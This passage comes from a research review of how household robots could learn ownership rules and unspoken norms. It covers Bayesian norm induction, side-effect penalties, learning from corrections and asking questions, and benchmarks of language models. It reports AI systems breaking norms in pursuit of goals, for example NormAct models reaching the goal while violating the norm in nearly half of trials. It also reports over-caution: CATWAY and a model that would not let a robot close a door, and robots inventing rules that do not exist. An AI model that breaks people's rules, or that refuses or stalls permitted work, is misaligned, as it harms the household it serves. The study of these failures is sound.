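Their own method combines behaviours instead of rewards. It learns skills that suit different users but all avoid what the whole crowd avoids, then picks among them to do the new task. The table gives averages over six simulated environments. A reward of 1 matches a robot given the safety rule, and a cost of 1 matches a robot that pursued only its task.

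| Method | Task reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the safety rule | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Pursues only the task | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Adds the crowd's reward to the task reward, equally weighted | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Combines skills (two versions) | 0.92 and 0.93 | 0.02 and 0.03 |

This is a strong result for rules that everybody shares, though the "crowd" was simulated and its judgments came from a known reward. When Lin and Brown flipped some of those judgments at random, safety got worse.

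In the experiments, the same situations and actions are unsafe for every user. The method treats what people agree on as a rule and what they disagree on as taste. Suppose the clips show people drinking from Ana's blue mug. Ana likes the clips where she drinks from it and dislikes the ones where Ben does. Her judgments look like an inconsistent taste in mugs if the robot's description of each clip leaves out who is drinking. If the description includes the drinker and the owner, Ana and Ben might well agree that using another person's mug without asking is wrong. Even thousands of people could supply only that general rule, because none of them would know which mug is Ana's.

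### One rule that binds people differently

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) includes ownership in the norms its learner considers. The learner assumes that most people around it follow the same norms while pursuing their own interests. It starts with 68 candidate norms, including "If a cell is not your property, don't move there", where a cell is one square of the simulated world. The same rule applies to everyone, but "your" refers to whoever is following it, so the rule keeps Ana out of Ben's room without keeping Ben out. A single list of forbidden places cannot represent this kind of agent-relative rule.

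The learner gives each norm a starting probability of 5%. Whenever somebody acts, it calculates how likely that action would be if the norm were in force, and updates the probability by Bayes' rule. It follows a norm once the probability reaches 95%. Getting from 5% to 95% takes evidence that favors the norm by 361 to 1, so Ben's three mornings with the plain mug, at 420 to 1, would be just enough.

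Watching several people also helps distinguish prohibition from dislike. If one person in ten would find Ana's mug ugly enough to avoid, three non-owners would all avoid it for that reason only once in a thousand cases, assuming their tastes are independent. A flat with two residents has only one non-owner of the mug, but this is partly made up for because the rule also covers other people's belongings in general. Ben leaving Ana's mug alone and Ana leaving Ben's razor alone are both evidence for it.

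Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested the method in a simulated orchard beside a river. Agents earn a point for every apple they eat, and apples grow back more slowly if nobody cleans the river. Three experienced agents followed five norms, including one against taking apples from another agent's territory. A newcomer learned most of the norms within 300 steps by watching them, whereas earlier methods that learn by trial and error had needed millions of steps.

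It also picked up many norms that didn't exist. By the end it had found 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it had accepted were real. That share fell to 6% when the experienced agents followed just one norm.

The newcomer inferred some of the false norms from things that never happened. One agent regularly cleaned the river, so it rarely got very dirty, and nobody moved around while it was more than 55% dirty. The newcomer concluded that moving at such times was forbidden. A robot that arrived in November could similarly see nobody use the balcony and conclude that it was off limits.

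Other mistakes came from treating each norm separately. When Ben leaves Ana's mug alone, this fits a ban on her mug, on blue mugs, on everything on the desk and on everything she owns. A learner that compared these rules would attribute the evidence to the best one and become less confident in the rest. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner becomes more confident in all of them, which saves computing time but leads it to infer many rules that don't exist. Three-year-olds who object when a puppet plays with rubbish in the wrong way also see too many rules, though probably for different reasons.

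In another experiment, old agents died and newcomers replaced them. A lifespan of 50 steps was long enough for agents to pass on a prohibition against eating too many apples. Duties specific to a role were lost even with lifespans of 600 steps, partly because a newcomer had only one other agent in its role to learn from. Household rules that apply to a single person, such as one that bans only Ben from using the good knives, would be hard to learn for the same reason.

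Ownership is much easier to identify in the orchard than in a flat. Coloured patches show whose territory is whose, so the learner never has to work out who owns anything. It also observes everything the others do and has the information that they all want apples. The candidate norms make no exception for the owner's consent, so if Ben borrowed the mug after Ana had nodded to him, the learner would count this as evidence against the rule.

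### Penalties for side effects

A robot that avoided breaking things, whether or not anybody seemed to care about them, would keep Ana's crystal glass safe. Side-effect penalties produce this kind of caution without the robot inferring any rule from the household. Designers reduce the robot's reward when it changes its surroundings, or its options, more than it needs to.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed one such penalty, relative reachability, in 2018. It compares the current state *s* with a baseline *b*, the state the flat would be in if the robot had done nothing:

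penalty(s) = average over all states x of max(0, R(b, x) − R(s, x))

R(b, x) measures how easily the robot could get from *b* to *x*. It is 1 if the robot is already there, falls with every extra step, and is 0 if *x* is out of reach. The robot therefore incurs a penalty for every state it has made harder to reach.

Suppose a state's reachability falls by 1% for each step needed to reach it. If the robot breaks a vase, it can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole. If those states make up half of all states, and the robot could have reached them easily, the penalty is nearly 0.5 and permanent.

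Now suppose the robot takes Ana's mug and serves Ben coffee in it. If the robot can put the mug back on the desk in three steps, no state has become more than 3% less reachable, so the penalty is at most 0.03. Once the robot has washed the mug and put it back, the penalty is zero. The penalty for going into Ben's bedroom is just as small, because the robot can always come out again.

Ana would object to both, but not because she or the robot has fewer options. A stronger penalty wouldn't help. The penalty for the returned mug is zero and would stay zero if multiplied by a hundred, while the robot would become too cautious to do its chores.

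Side-effect penalties can be large even for changes people want. If Ana asks for an omelette, the robot has to crack an egg, and it can't undo that any more than it could undo breaking the vase. If as many states contain the whole egg as the whole vase, the penalties are equal. Any penalty weight low enough to let the robot make the omelette would also let it break the vase for a task of the same value. The penalties in Shah and colleagues' battery world had the same problem.

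Alexander Turner and colleagues suggested attainable utility preservation in 2019. Their penalty looks at a set of auxiliary goals, which can be as arbitrary as reward functions chosen at random, and asks how much an action changes the robot's ability to pursue each one:

penalty(s, a) = average over all goals i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

Here Qᵢ is how well the robot could do at goal *i* after taking the action. The penalty covers gains as well as losses, which discourages a robot from collecting keys and other sources of power that its task doesn't require.

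The penalty for borrowing the mug is still very small, because the robot can afterwards do almost everything it could do before. The designers could add an auxiliary goal that nobody but Ana touches the mug, and the robot would then be penalized for picking it up, but they would need to know the rule already.

Both penalties also measure what the robot can do, which may differ from what Ana can do. If the robot puts her mug in a high cupboard that only it can open, it loses hardly any options, but she can no longer get her mug.

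Still, penalties help in one case where methods that depend on evidence fail. Ana has never walked near the glass on the cabinet, and Ben has never been tempted to take it, so neither RLSP nor constraint inference has any evidence about it. A penalty for irreversible change protects the glass from the first day. It would also discourage the robot from throwing away Ben's only copy of a letter, but it would discourage throwing away an old receipt just as strongly.

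### Learning where things go

The living room on the first day also shows how Ana and Ben like to arrange their things. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (Ramachandruni and Chernova, 2025) tested whether a machine could continue somebody's arrangement. Seventy-two people each arranged six sets of household objects in one of 15 environments, such as a fridge, a pantry or a bathroom cabinet. A model then saw up to five of a person's arrangements and part of the sixth, and had to place the remaining objects.

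Their own system uses a large language model, GPT-4, to write rules for each earlier arrangement. It merges these rules into one description that allows an object to have several acceptable places, then fills in the unfinished room. It put 59% of objects where the person had put them. A similar system that summarised the person's preferences in ordinary text got 53% right, and one that used a single earlier arrangement got 44%. The models were better at grouping objects than at choosing the right shelf for a group. GPT-4 is now old, so a current model would probably score higher.

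An exact match may be too strict a test. Ramachandruni and Chernova also asked 108 people to judge the predictions. Depending on the type of furniture, between 38% and 61% of the judges thought the new system's arrangement matched the person's preferences perfectly. The judges tolerated most differences, but objected when the robot put an unrelated item in a place with a special purpose, such as a fridge's vegetable drawer.

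Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, asked what such choices depend on. They proposed four factors:

- *spatial practicality*, or whether a thing fits naturally in the space;
- *habitual convenience*, or whether the things people use most are easy to reach;
- *semantic coherence*, or whether things used together are kept together;
- *commonsense appropriateness*, or whether a thing is where most people would look for it.

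In an online study, 63 participants arranged objects in two kitchen tasks and two living-room tasks, then rated 12 statements such as "I placed each item based on my everyday routine". The answers fell into four groups that broadly matched the proposed factors: spatial practicality, habitual convenience, semantic coherence and commonsense appropriateness. An increase of one standard deviation in spatial practicality or semantic coherence roughly tripled the odds of a participant giving their arrangement a higher satisfaction rating. The same increase in habitual convenience nearly doubled the odds, while commonsense appropriateness had no clear effect of its own.

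People differed greatly in where they put the same objects. On a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), the average similarity between two people's arrangements was 0.33 in the kitchen and 0.22 in the living room. Fashae and colleagues then built a planner that weighted the four factors according to a participant's answers. For the four participants they report, it put 40% to 90% of objects in the right place. That is encouraging, but four people are too few to show how well the planner would work in general.

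Ownership is not one of the four factors. Participants mentioned other people in their comments, and one preferred drawers because of a toddler. But each participant arranged the scene alone, so they had little reason to think about whose things they were moving. In a shared flat, ownership may explain many placements that seem to be for convenience. For example, Ana's mug is on her desk both because it is hers and because she drinks from it there.

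### Unspoken preferences from three examples

Watching people do chores can reveal habits that a still room doesn't show, such as washing fruit before cutting it. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring the Unspoken*, built a test with 290 such preferences in simulated homes, offices and shops. An agent sees three unlabelled demonstrations, then gets a vague instruction in a new scene, such as "Prepare an apple". The demonstrations contain several habits, and the agent has to work out which one matters in the new scene.

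The researchers compared models given video with models given an exact written record of the scene and actions. They also tested each model without demonstrations. The table gives the percentage of preferences that two of the models named correctly.

| | GPT-5.5, written record | Gemini 3.1 Pro, video |
|---|---|---|
| Where things go and how to handle them, with demonstrations | 92.5 | 63.3 |
| The same, without demonstrations | 82.0 | 31.9 |
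| The order in which to do things, with demonstrations | 78.0 | 52.1 |
| The same, without demonstrations | 18.7 | 14.3 |

GPT-5.5 chose where things go nearly as well when it hadn't watched anybody, since general knowledge suggests that milk goes in the fridge. It needed the demonstrations mainly to learn the order of tasks. The models also planned better when they first stated the preference in words. GPT-5.5's plans differed from the correct ones by an average of 14.0 steps when it planned straight from the demonstrations, 7.5 when it stated the preference first, and 5.0 when the researchers told it the preference. This suggests that most of the difficulty was in recognising what the person wanted.

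These results make it plausible that a robot could learn a household's routines from a few examples, if it can see well enough. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their data are synthetic and that they chose the relevant demonstrations for the agent. A robot in the flat would have to pick out the three relevant mornings from hundreds by itself.

### Where a thing belongs and who may touch it

A robot could learn perfectly where Ana's mug goes without learning that Ben may not use it. Whenever it found the mug in the sink, it would wash it and return it to her desk, which would probably please her. But if Ben then asked for coffee, the robot would fetch Ana's mug for him because it had learned where to find a clean one.

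The arrangement of objects gives a robot a clue to ownership if it reasons about territory as children do and knows that the desk is Ana's. But the systems described here predict where an object goes, and they would do this equally well if everything in the flat were shared. They treat a row of plain mugs by the kettle and a single mug on a desk only as information about where mugs are kept.

Knowing where a thing belongs can give the robot a reason to break a rule. Suppose Ben leaves his diary on the sofa, and the robot has learned that it belongs in his bedside drawer. To put the diary away, the robot would have to pick it up, go into his bedroom and open the drawer. A considerate guest who also knew where it belonged would leave it on the sofa, or perhaps put it outside his door.

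## Can a robot learn ownership rules from corrections and questions?

Ben could tell the robot in a few words what it may not do with his diary, either by stopping it as it reaches for the sofa or by answering if it asks first. The robot would then no longer have to guess from his habits.

### What one remark conveys

Tan and colleagues describe a person stopping their cleaning robot from picking up a mug by shouting "Don't, that's Casey's!" They find three pieces of information in the shout: the mug belongs to Casey, the robot must not pick it up, and the reason is that it is Casey's. That reason implies a general rule, which should also keep the robot away from Casey's scarf.

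Most remarks contain less than this. "This is my desk" names an owner but doesn't forbid anything. "Don't throw this wallet away" forbids something without giving a reason, and "Don't touch dirty things" states a rule without mentioning a particular object. A robot that has to learn from whatever people say must take in each piece separately and infer the missing ones.

Tan and colleagues' robot therefore keeps three kinds of record:

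- *Ownership probabilities.* For every object, the robot stores the probability that each person it knows owns it. These needn't add up to 1, because Ana and Ben may own the sofa together.
- *Permissions for single objects.* These record that somebody has allowed or forbidden an action on one particular thing. They can also hold exceptions, as when Blake lets the robot handle everything he owns except his favourite pencil.
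- *Rules.* Each rule forbids an action under certain conditions, such as "forbid throwing away if anybody owns it". A condition can mention an object's owner, its colour or the area it is in.

The rules can only forbid. The robot treats everything else as allowed, which is natural liberty.

The robot is rarely certain who owns an object, so its rules give probabilities too. If it is 75% sure that a wallet belongs to Alexis, and knows of no other possible owner, the rule against throwing away owned objects applies to the wallet with probability 0.75. The robot does not throw the wallet away if that probability is above a threshold, which the user has to choose.

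### From single bans to a rule

Suppose the robot has learned that it may pick up a blue cushion from the sofa and a plain mug from the kitchen. Ana then stops it from picking up her mug, which is also blue and is on her desk. The robot looks for a rule that forbids this action without forbidding anything it is allowed to do.

The robot starts with the broadest possible rule, "forbid picking up anything", which wrongly covers the cushion and the plain mug. It then tries adding conditions. "If it is blue" still covers the cushion. "If Ana owns it" covers neither permitted object, so the robot can adopt that rule. But "if it is on the desk" fits the examples equally well, and the robot needs another example, such as a ban on touching Ana's hat in the hall, to tell which rule is right.

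If Ana later lets the robot pick up her umbrella, the robot narrows the rule. It looks for a condition that covers the umbrella but as few forbidden things as possible, and makes an exception for everything that meets that condition. The new rule might forbid picking up Ana's things everywhere except in the hall. The robot updates its rules in this way after each example, whereas most older rule-learning methods needed a large set of examples at the start.

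People can also state a rule outright, though they tend to leave out its exceptions. Someone who says "Don't touch my stuff!" may only mean while they're using it, but they almost never mean that the robot shouldn't touch anyone's stuff. The robot therefore narrows a stated rule if the rule conflicts with something the robot knows it may do, but never widens the rule.

For any of this to work, the robot needs some idea of who owns the objects nobody has mentioned. It estimates ownership by comparing each object with those whose owners it knows, using position, colour and when each person last handled it. The robot will probably treat an unclaimed notebook next to Ana's mug as Ana's, much as a child would who judges ownership by whose space an object is in.

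### Inferring an owner from a ban

If the robot knows that it must not throw away other people's things, a ban can also reveal that an object has an owner. Tan and colleagues calculate this with Bayes' rule:

P(owned | ban) = P(ban | owned) × P(owned) / P(ban)

Suppose the robot is about to put an old newspaper in the bin and estimates a 0.4 probability that somebody owns it. Ana says, "Don't throw that away." If the newspaper has an owner, the rule makes a ban certain. If no other rule could explain the ban, an ownerless newspaper would never prompt one, so P(ban) is also 0.4. Given the ban, the probability that somebody owns the newspaper is therefore 0.4/0.4, or 1.

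If people would also ban the robot from throwing away an ownerless newspaper half the time, perhaps because paper goes in a different bin, P(ban) is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.7. The probability that the newspaper has an owner then rises only to 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57.

Tan and colleagues' system uses the robot's own list of rules to estimate the chance that a ban has a reason other than ownership. A robot with no rule about recycling has no other explanation for the ban, so it will conclude with certainty that the object is owned. This could lead to many mistakes in a home, because in the families Dahl observed, most of the things mothers told their toddlers not to do involved danger or mess, and very few involved property.

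The robot also learns little from the ban about who the owner is. Suppose it began with a 0.25 chance that the newspaper was Ana's and, independently, a 0.2 chance that it was Ben's. The chance that it belonged to at least one of them was then 0.4. In the simpler case, the ban raises Ana's chance to 0.63 and Ben's to 0.5. The robot is now certain that the newspaper has an owner, but Ana is still only slightly more likely than Ben to own it.

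A robot that infers owners from rules and rules from owners has to decide which to revise after an unexpected ban. Ideally it would weigh every combination of rules and owners at once, but Tan and colleagues had no principled way to say how likely each rule was to begin with, so they used a rule of thumb. The robot looks for new rules only if more than 10% of the permissions people have given it conflict with its current rules. Otherwise it keeps its rules and infers that the object probably has an owner it hadn't identified.

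### Twenty blocks and three owners

Tan and colleagues tested the system in a simulation with 20 coloured blocks and three people. Each person owned five blocks, and the other five belonged to nobody. The robot had to learn not to throw away any owned block, not to pick up the second person's blocks and not to collect red ones. The table shows how often its rules gave the right answer, averaged over 100 trials. In the uncertain condition, the robot was only 40% to 80% sure of each ownership relation.

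| Blocks the robot had permissions for | Owners certain | Owners uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.5% | 88.9% |
| Half | 94.5% | 84.2% |
| A quarter | 78.7% | 76.1% |

A robot that assumed everything was allowed would be right 58.3% of the time, because most blocks were fine to pick up and to collect. Learning from permissions for even five blocks improved on that. When the robot knew for certain who owned the blocks and had permissions for at least half of them, the rules it learned also meant much the same as the real ones. With less information, the learned rules often meant something different, even when they gave the right answers. For example, a rule based on a corner of the table can work until someone moves her blocks.

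The robot also learned who owned what fairly well. After being told who owned half the blocks, it identified the owners of the rest with about 90% accuracy. But the simulation made this easy. Each person's blocks lay close together, and owners handled a block once every 10 seconds on average, compared with once every 1,000 seconds for everyone else. In the flat, use could be a less reliable clue to ownership, since Ben may sit on Ana's sofa more often than she does.

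In *Whose Is This?*, Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) tested a much cruder version of the cue from use, which names the last person to use an object as its owner. In a simulated home with three people, this rule correctly identified the owner of every object that only its owner used, 60% of objects that other people sometimes borrowed, and 11% of objects that several people used about equally. Tan and colleagues' full system would presumably do better, since it also uses position and what people say.

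In a final simulation, the robot started with no knowledge of the rules or the owners and had to collect or throw away every block it was allowed to. Whenever it made a mistake, somebody told it whether the action was allowed and, if ownership mattered, who owned the block.

| Task | Mistakes if everything is assumed allowed | Mistakes while learning |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the blocks | 8.75 | 6.30 |
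| Throw the blocks away | 15 | 6.32 |

The robot made 58% fewer mistakes when throwing blocks away, but only 28% fewer when collecting them. It learned quickly, given that it had only 20 examples. But by the time it finished the job in Ana's living room, it would still have reached for about six wrong things or left some rubbish behind.

Tan and colleagues also put the system on a real robot called Baxter. When it tried to throw away a red object, a user said, "No Baxter, that's mine!" It went on clearing the table but left the other red objects, which it correctly inferred were also his. A second user then told it to throw away the first red object, and it refused and apologised. But when the second user claimed the object was his alone, the robot threw it away. Four-year-olds are more sceptical. In the study by Blake and colleagues, they were at chance in judging who owned a toy when one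 character claimed it while another was holding it.

### Learning only after the mistake

The system can accept a rule in advance if somebody thinks to state one, but it never asks. It treats every action as allowed until someone forbids it, so it learns most prohibitions by starting to break them. This is tolerable if Ana is in the room and the robot is only picking up her mug, but a correction may come too late if the robot is feeding her letters into a shredder.

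The simulated teacher also noticed every mistake. When nobody objected, the robot stored its guess as another example of what was allowed. In a real home, if Ana is at work when the robot throws away her old magazines, it will record that throwing them away was fine and be more confident next time. Excessive caution is just as hard to correct, because Ana may never notice that the robot has been avoiding a drawer she would let it open.

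A robot can learn from other people's behavior as well as from its own mistakes. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's orchard simulation, newcomers inferred norms by watching others follow or break them. But Tan and colleagues' rules cover only the robot's own actions, so their robot can't represent that Ana may use her mug but Ben may not.

The robot can't represent borrowing either, because its rules can't specify when a permission begins and ends. If Ana lends Ben her mug for the weekend, the robot can record that handling the mug is now allowed, but it won't return to the old rule on Monday unless somebody tells it to. The conditions Tan and colleagues list also describe the object, not the person giving the order. A robot that had learned not to pick up Ana's things might therefore refuse to bring Ana her own mug until she made an exception.

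### Asking which things may change

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, start from the opposite default, residual prohibition. Their robot sorts the features of its surroundings into those it may change, those it must not change, and those whose status is unknown. It treats the unknown ones as forbidden until somebody says otherwise, but it can ask whether it may change them.

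Asking about everything would be "unbearably tedious" for the user, so the robot first works out which questions could matter. In one example, it has to reach a switch as quickly as it safely can. The fastest route would dirty a carpet. Other routes require opening a door, and the quicker of these also require moving one of two boxes. The robot never asks about a third box in the room, because it would have no reason to move it whatever the user said about everything else. It also has no reason to ask about the other two boxes unless it may open the door.

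Suppose the robot can ask only one question. It can reach Ana's balcony in 10 minutes by a route it knows is allowed. Crossing her pale rug would take 4 minutes and moving her box of papers would take 6, but either might be off limits. If the robot asks about the rug, the worst outcome is that only the box is allowed. The robot then takes 10 minutes, 4 more than if it had asked about the box. If it asks about the box, the worst outcome is that only the rug is allowed, and it loses 6 minutes by taking the 10-minute route instead of crossing the rug. It should therefore ask about the rug.

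This is the minimax-regret question, the one with the smallest worst-case loss compared with any other question. Zhang and colleagues proved that their algorithm finds it, and ran 1,500 trials in a simulated office with ten carpets placed at random. A simpler method that built up its question greedily did nearly as well when the robot could ask about only a few carpets. Their algorithm had its largest advantage when the robot could ask about four carpets out of ten that mattered.

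Sometimes no safe plan exists until the user permits something. Zhang, Durfee and Singh address this case in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*. Their method is meant to find a safe plan, or prove that none exists, while asking the user about as few side effects as possible.

These methods would protect Ana's mug from the first day, because the robot wouldn't move it without permission. They would protect Ben's bedroom much less, because Zhang and colleagues count the robot's own location among the things it may freely change. That seems harmless in an office with a switch, but in the flat it would let the robot enter Ben's room without asking, as long as it changed nothing there.

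They also assume that an answer about one object gives the robot no information about any other, though they mention that it could ask about a single box if it knew that the same rule covered all the boxes. Ownership often links objects in this way. If the robot learns that the mug is Ana's, and that it must leave her things alone, it needn't ask about her notebook. Asking "Whose mug is this?" could therefore settle many cases, provided the robot already has a rule about owners, whereas "May I move this mug?" settles only one. Tan and colleagues' system could generalise from either answer, but it can't ask either question.

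### Go ahead, refrain or ask

Whether the robot should ask depends on how likely a prohibition is and how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that using something forbidden costs 10 units of annoyance, needlessly leaving something alone costs 3, and interrupting somebody with a question costs 1. If *p* is the probability that an action is forbidden, the expected costs are:

- going ahead: 10*p*
- refraining: 3(1 − *p*)
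- asking: 1, if the answer is always right

Going ahead has a lower expected loss than asking when 10*p* is less than 1, which means *p* is below 0.10. Refraining has a lower expected loss than asking when 3(1 − *p*) is less than 1, which means *p* is above 0.67. Between those values, the robot should ask. If it had put the probability of a prohibition at 0.57, the figure it reached for the newspaper's ownership, it would still have good reason to ask.

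The same calculation gives different thresholds when the costs change.

| Situation | Wrongful act | Needless restraint | Question | Go ahead below | Refrain above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a mug | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Throwing away a drawing | 100 | 3 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| Straightening a cushion | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Using a mug while Ana is on the phone | 10 | 3 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
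| Using a mug while nobody is home | 10 | 3 | none possible | 0.23 | 0.23 |

The robot should never ask about the cushion, because the penalty for touching it when that is forbidden is no larger than the penalty for asking. Asking about the mug is worthwhile only if the penalty for asking is no more than about 2.3.

The figure of 1 for a question applies only if the person answering is right. But the robot may ask Ben about Ana's mug, and only Ana can give that permission. If Ben wrongly says yes in one out of five cases where Ana would have said no, the figure rises to 1 + 2*p*. The robot should then ask only in the narrower range where *p* is between 0.125 and 0.40. Above 0.40, it should leave the mug alone until Ana comes home.

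*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) uses the same kind of calculation to decide whether a robot controlled by a language model should carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse. It distinguishes four kinds of instruction: clear, ambiguous, impossible and unsafe. The penalty is 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction, 4 for refusing a clear one and 1 for asking about a clear one. Asking about an unsafe instruction has a penalty of 2, because a person who insists may persuade the robot to carry it out. When the only doubt is whether an instruction is clear or unsafe, the robot carries it out if the chance that it is unsafe is below 1 in 19, refuses if the chance is above 3 in 5, and asks if it is in between.

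A rule like this needs reliable probabilities, which are hard to get from language models. Derner asked three small models to classify each instruction ten times. Depending on the model and its settings, all ten answers agreed for 74% to 98% of the instructions, so counting votes usually gave a probability of 0 or 1. CATWAY therefore also has the model rate how ambiguous, impossible and risky each instruction is, and learns from 432 labelled household instructions how to convert the votes and ratings into probabilities.

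On 441 other household instructions, the average cost per instruction was 0.28 with CATWAY and 0.83 when the models simply chose what to do. Telling the models the costs lowered their average only to 0.57. CATWAY also carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the household test and two other settings, even after a person insisted.

But CATWAY also made the robot more hesitant. It asked questions about 29% of the household instructions and carried out only 72% of the clear ones, compared with 23% and 92% for the models on their own. People might not put up for long with a robot that fails to act at once on more than a quarter of clear requests. Derner's tests also concern the instruction as a whole, but a robot told to "clear the living room" may be right to start and still need to ask about the mug on the desk.

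### Mistakes that the robot can't undo

If a robot can undo an action, trying it and waiting for an objection can be better than asking first. Kim and colleagues build this into their scoring of ambiguous instructions. If Ana asks for "that box" and there are two, the robot may bring one and swap it if she corrects it, but it gets only one such attempt. It must ask before throwing something away, changing a device's settings or touching anything private.

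Current models do well at this kind of exchange. Averaged over the best model from each of several providers, the pass rate was about 88% both on ambiguous instructions and on changing course after a correction. But these episodes test what a robot does once it has a reason for doubt or has heard an objection, and with the mug on the desk it may have neither. A robot can't know to ask before touching something private unless it recognises that the thing is private, which is much of what it was trying to learn.

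Reversibility is also a poor guide to what owners mind. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some features could be "revertible", so that a robot may open a door if it closes it again before finishing its task. This is a sensible option for doors, but borrowing the mug and putting it back would count as harmless, just as it would under a side-effect penalty. Reading Ana's letter would irreversibly invade her privacy, even though it leaves the paper unchanged.

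A robot's estimate of the harm from a wrongful act has to include the offence to the owner as well as the damage to the object. An engineer could plausibly estimate what a vase is worth, but it is much harder to put a number on how much Ben would mind the robot opening his diary, and that number would have to come from Ben.

### How many questions a household will answer

Hashimoto and colleagues' system, COIN, is designed to ask questions only when necessary. A language model (GPT-4o, now an old one) estimates how likely each family member is to own an object, based on their roles and occupations, a week's record of who used what, and the objects nearby. The system then lists plausible owners, using a cut-off chosen from earlier examples so that the list should include the true owner at least 80% of the time. It uses the list to estimate how uncertain each object's ownership is, and asks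 about the most uncertain ones.

COIN correctly identified the owners of 98.8% of the 34 objects, including shared ones, but it asked an average of 28.4 questions, only about six fewer than asking about every object once. Without questions, its accuracy was 57.4%, slightly worse than naming the last person to use each object (58.8%) and clearly worse than naming whoever used it most (64.7%). When the researchers removed either the record of use or the family's roles, accuracy stayed almost the same, but the robot asked 32 or 33 questions. Nearly all of the improvement came from asking people, and the inference mainly saved a few questions.

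Asking fewer questions can leave a robot's mistakes undetected. *Toward Ownership Understanding of Objects* describes ActOwL, which picks the questions it expects to learn most from and skips objects that a language model judges to be shared. In Hashimoto and colleagues' comparison, ActOwL asked around 20 questions and got 67.4% of the objects right. If a language model wrongly judges a mug on a desk to be shared, a robot that skips shared objects won't discover the error by asking.

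A family might accept 28 questions in the first week, since most of the answers would stay true for months. The calculation for a single decision leaves out this benefit. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 5% chance that it mustn't use Ana's mug. Using it once has an expected penalty of 0.5, which is less than the penalty for asking a question. But if the robot uses the mug on 20 mornings and Ana never sees this happen, the expected penalty is 10, which one question on the first morning would have avoided.

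Some designers directly limit how many questions a robot asks. In *PACT* (2026), the prompts used to decide whether an assistance robot should ask about a person's intentions include a daily question limit and the number already asked. A robot with such a limit ought to save its questions for things it could ruin. Careful wording can also make questions easier to answer. The robot in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) puts the available options into one short question, and COIN names the one or two most likely owners and adds "someone else".

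A robot could ask fewer questions if it watched for longer. *COOL* (Huber, Hammele and Pirk, 2026) describes a robot that moves around an office recording who handles what, and returns to rooms where it expects to learn more. It labels each object as belonging to one person, shared or of unknown ownership. Tested on a made-up log of one office day, it answered every question about ownership correctly, but only a third without its record of who had handled what. It would be natural for the robot to ask somebody when an object's owner is unknown, but COOL learns ownership without dialogue.

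Being watched may bother people more than being asked questions. In *Towards Natural Language Environment* (2026), participants generally trusted robots with routine jobs such as taking out the rubbish, but worried about leaving more personal tasks entirely to them. One said it "feels like being watched" when robots come into the bedroom and handle personal things. A robot that followed Ben around to avoid asking about his diary would probably annoy him more than one that asked.

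People also differ in when they want a robot to ask. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) reports that some care-home residents were content for a robot to knock and then come in, while another wanted it to wait for permission. At Ben's door, the robot would need to know which he prefers, and knocking and waiting a few seconds is probably the least intrusive way to find out.

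## Do current AI models respect unstated household rules?

A robot that has never met Ben may still be able to work out that it should knock. The AI models that now plan robots' actions learned from enormous amounts of human-made text and images, presumably including etiquette columns, novels and complaints about flatmates who drink other people's milk. People have written down most of the rules that Ana and Ben leave unsaid, so such a model doesn't need to infer the rule about other people's mugs from Ana's flat, something RLSP couldn't do anyway.

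A robot that knows a rule can still break it, either because it doesn't notice that the rule applies to the mug on the desk or because moving the mug would finish the job sooner. People fail in both ways. A guest who agrees that other people's letters are private may read one on the hall table without thinking, or may realise that he shouldn't and read it anyway.

General knowledge doesn't include local facts either, such as which mug is Ana's. When Huber and colleagues asked a language model who owned things in their simulated office, without giving it the robot's records, it got none of the answers right.

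### Judging a robot from a picture

The simplest test of whether a model knows a rule is to ask it. *RobotEQ* (Fang, Lian and colleagues, 2026) showed models a picture from a robot's viewpoint, described a possible next action, and asked whether it would be proper. At least three people had judged each of the 3,171 actions. One motivating example was a robot that fetches a cup of water as asked but uses someone else's glass.

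GPT-5.5 did best, scoring 73.9 out of 100, compared with 89.6 for people. The score gives equal weight to proper and improper actions, so a model can't do well by approving of everything. GPT-5.5 was particularly strong on privacy and politeness. Some of its mistakes came from too much caution. For example, it was reluctant to let the robot close the bedroom door while a homeowner was changing clothes inside.

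Fang and colleagues also gave the models documents about social norms to use. This raised the score of Doubao, a weaker model, from 60.3 to 69.2 on the computer-generated pictures. GPT-5.5, the strongest model, stayed at about 72, probably because it had already learned most of what the documents contained. Part of the remaining gap between GPT-5.5 and people may be disagreement about manners, since the annotators all had advanced degrees and a background in AI, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the group lacked cultural diversity.

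However, asking a model whether an action is proper signals that manners are relevant. Ana's robot gets no such hint when she asks it to clear the living room.

### A thirsty visitor and a lost ball

NormAct tests models without the hint. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro a first-person view of each of their 550 simulated scenes, an everyday goal, and a fixed list of actions such as taking an object, knocking on a door or speaking to someone. The model replied with a sequence of actions and had up to three rounds to finish. The researchers scored only the actions, so a model got no credit for describing good manners if it then cut in line.

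Each model did every scene three times with the same goal, once with no cue, once with a broad reminder such as "Please follow traffic rules" (a category cue), and once with the specific rule.

Without a cue, the models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials and followed the norm in 24.7%. In nearly half of the trials (779 of 1,650), they reached the goal but broke the norm.

Two of the tasks resemble the problems in Ana's flat. In one, the robot plays a visitor who wants a drink at a friend's house. In the other, the friend asks it to help find his ball, which is in a bedroom with the door open. With 50 scenes and three models, each task had 150 trials per cue.

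| | No cue | Category cue | Specific rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others' belongings: rule kept | 56.0% | 93.3% | 100.0% |
| Others' belongings: rule kept and goal reached | 34.0% | 60.7% | 59.3% |
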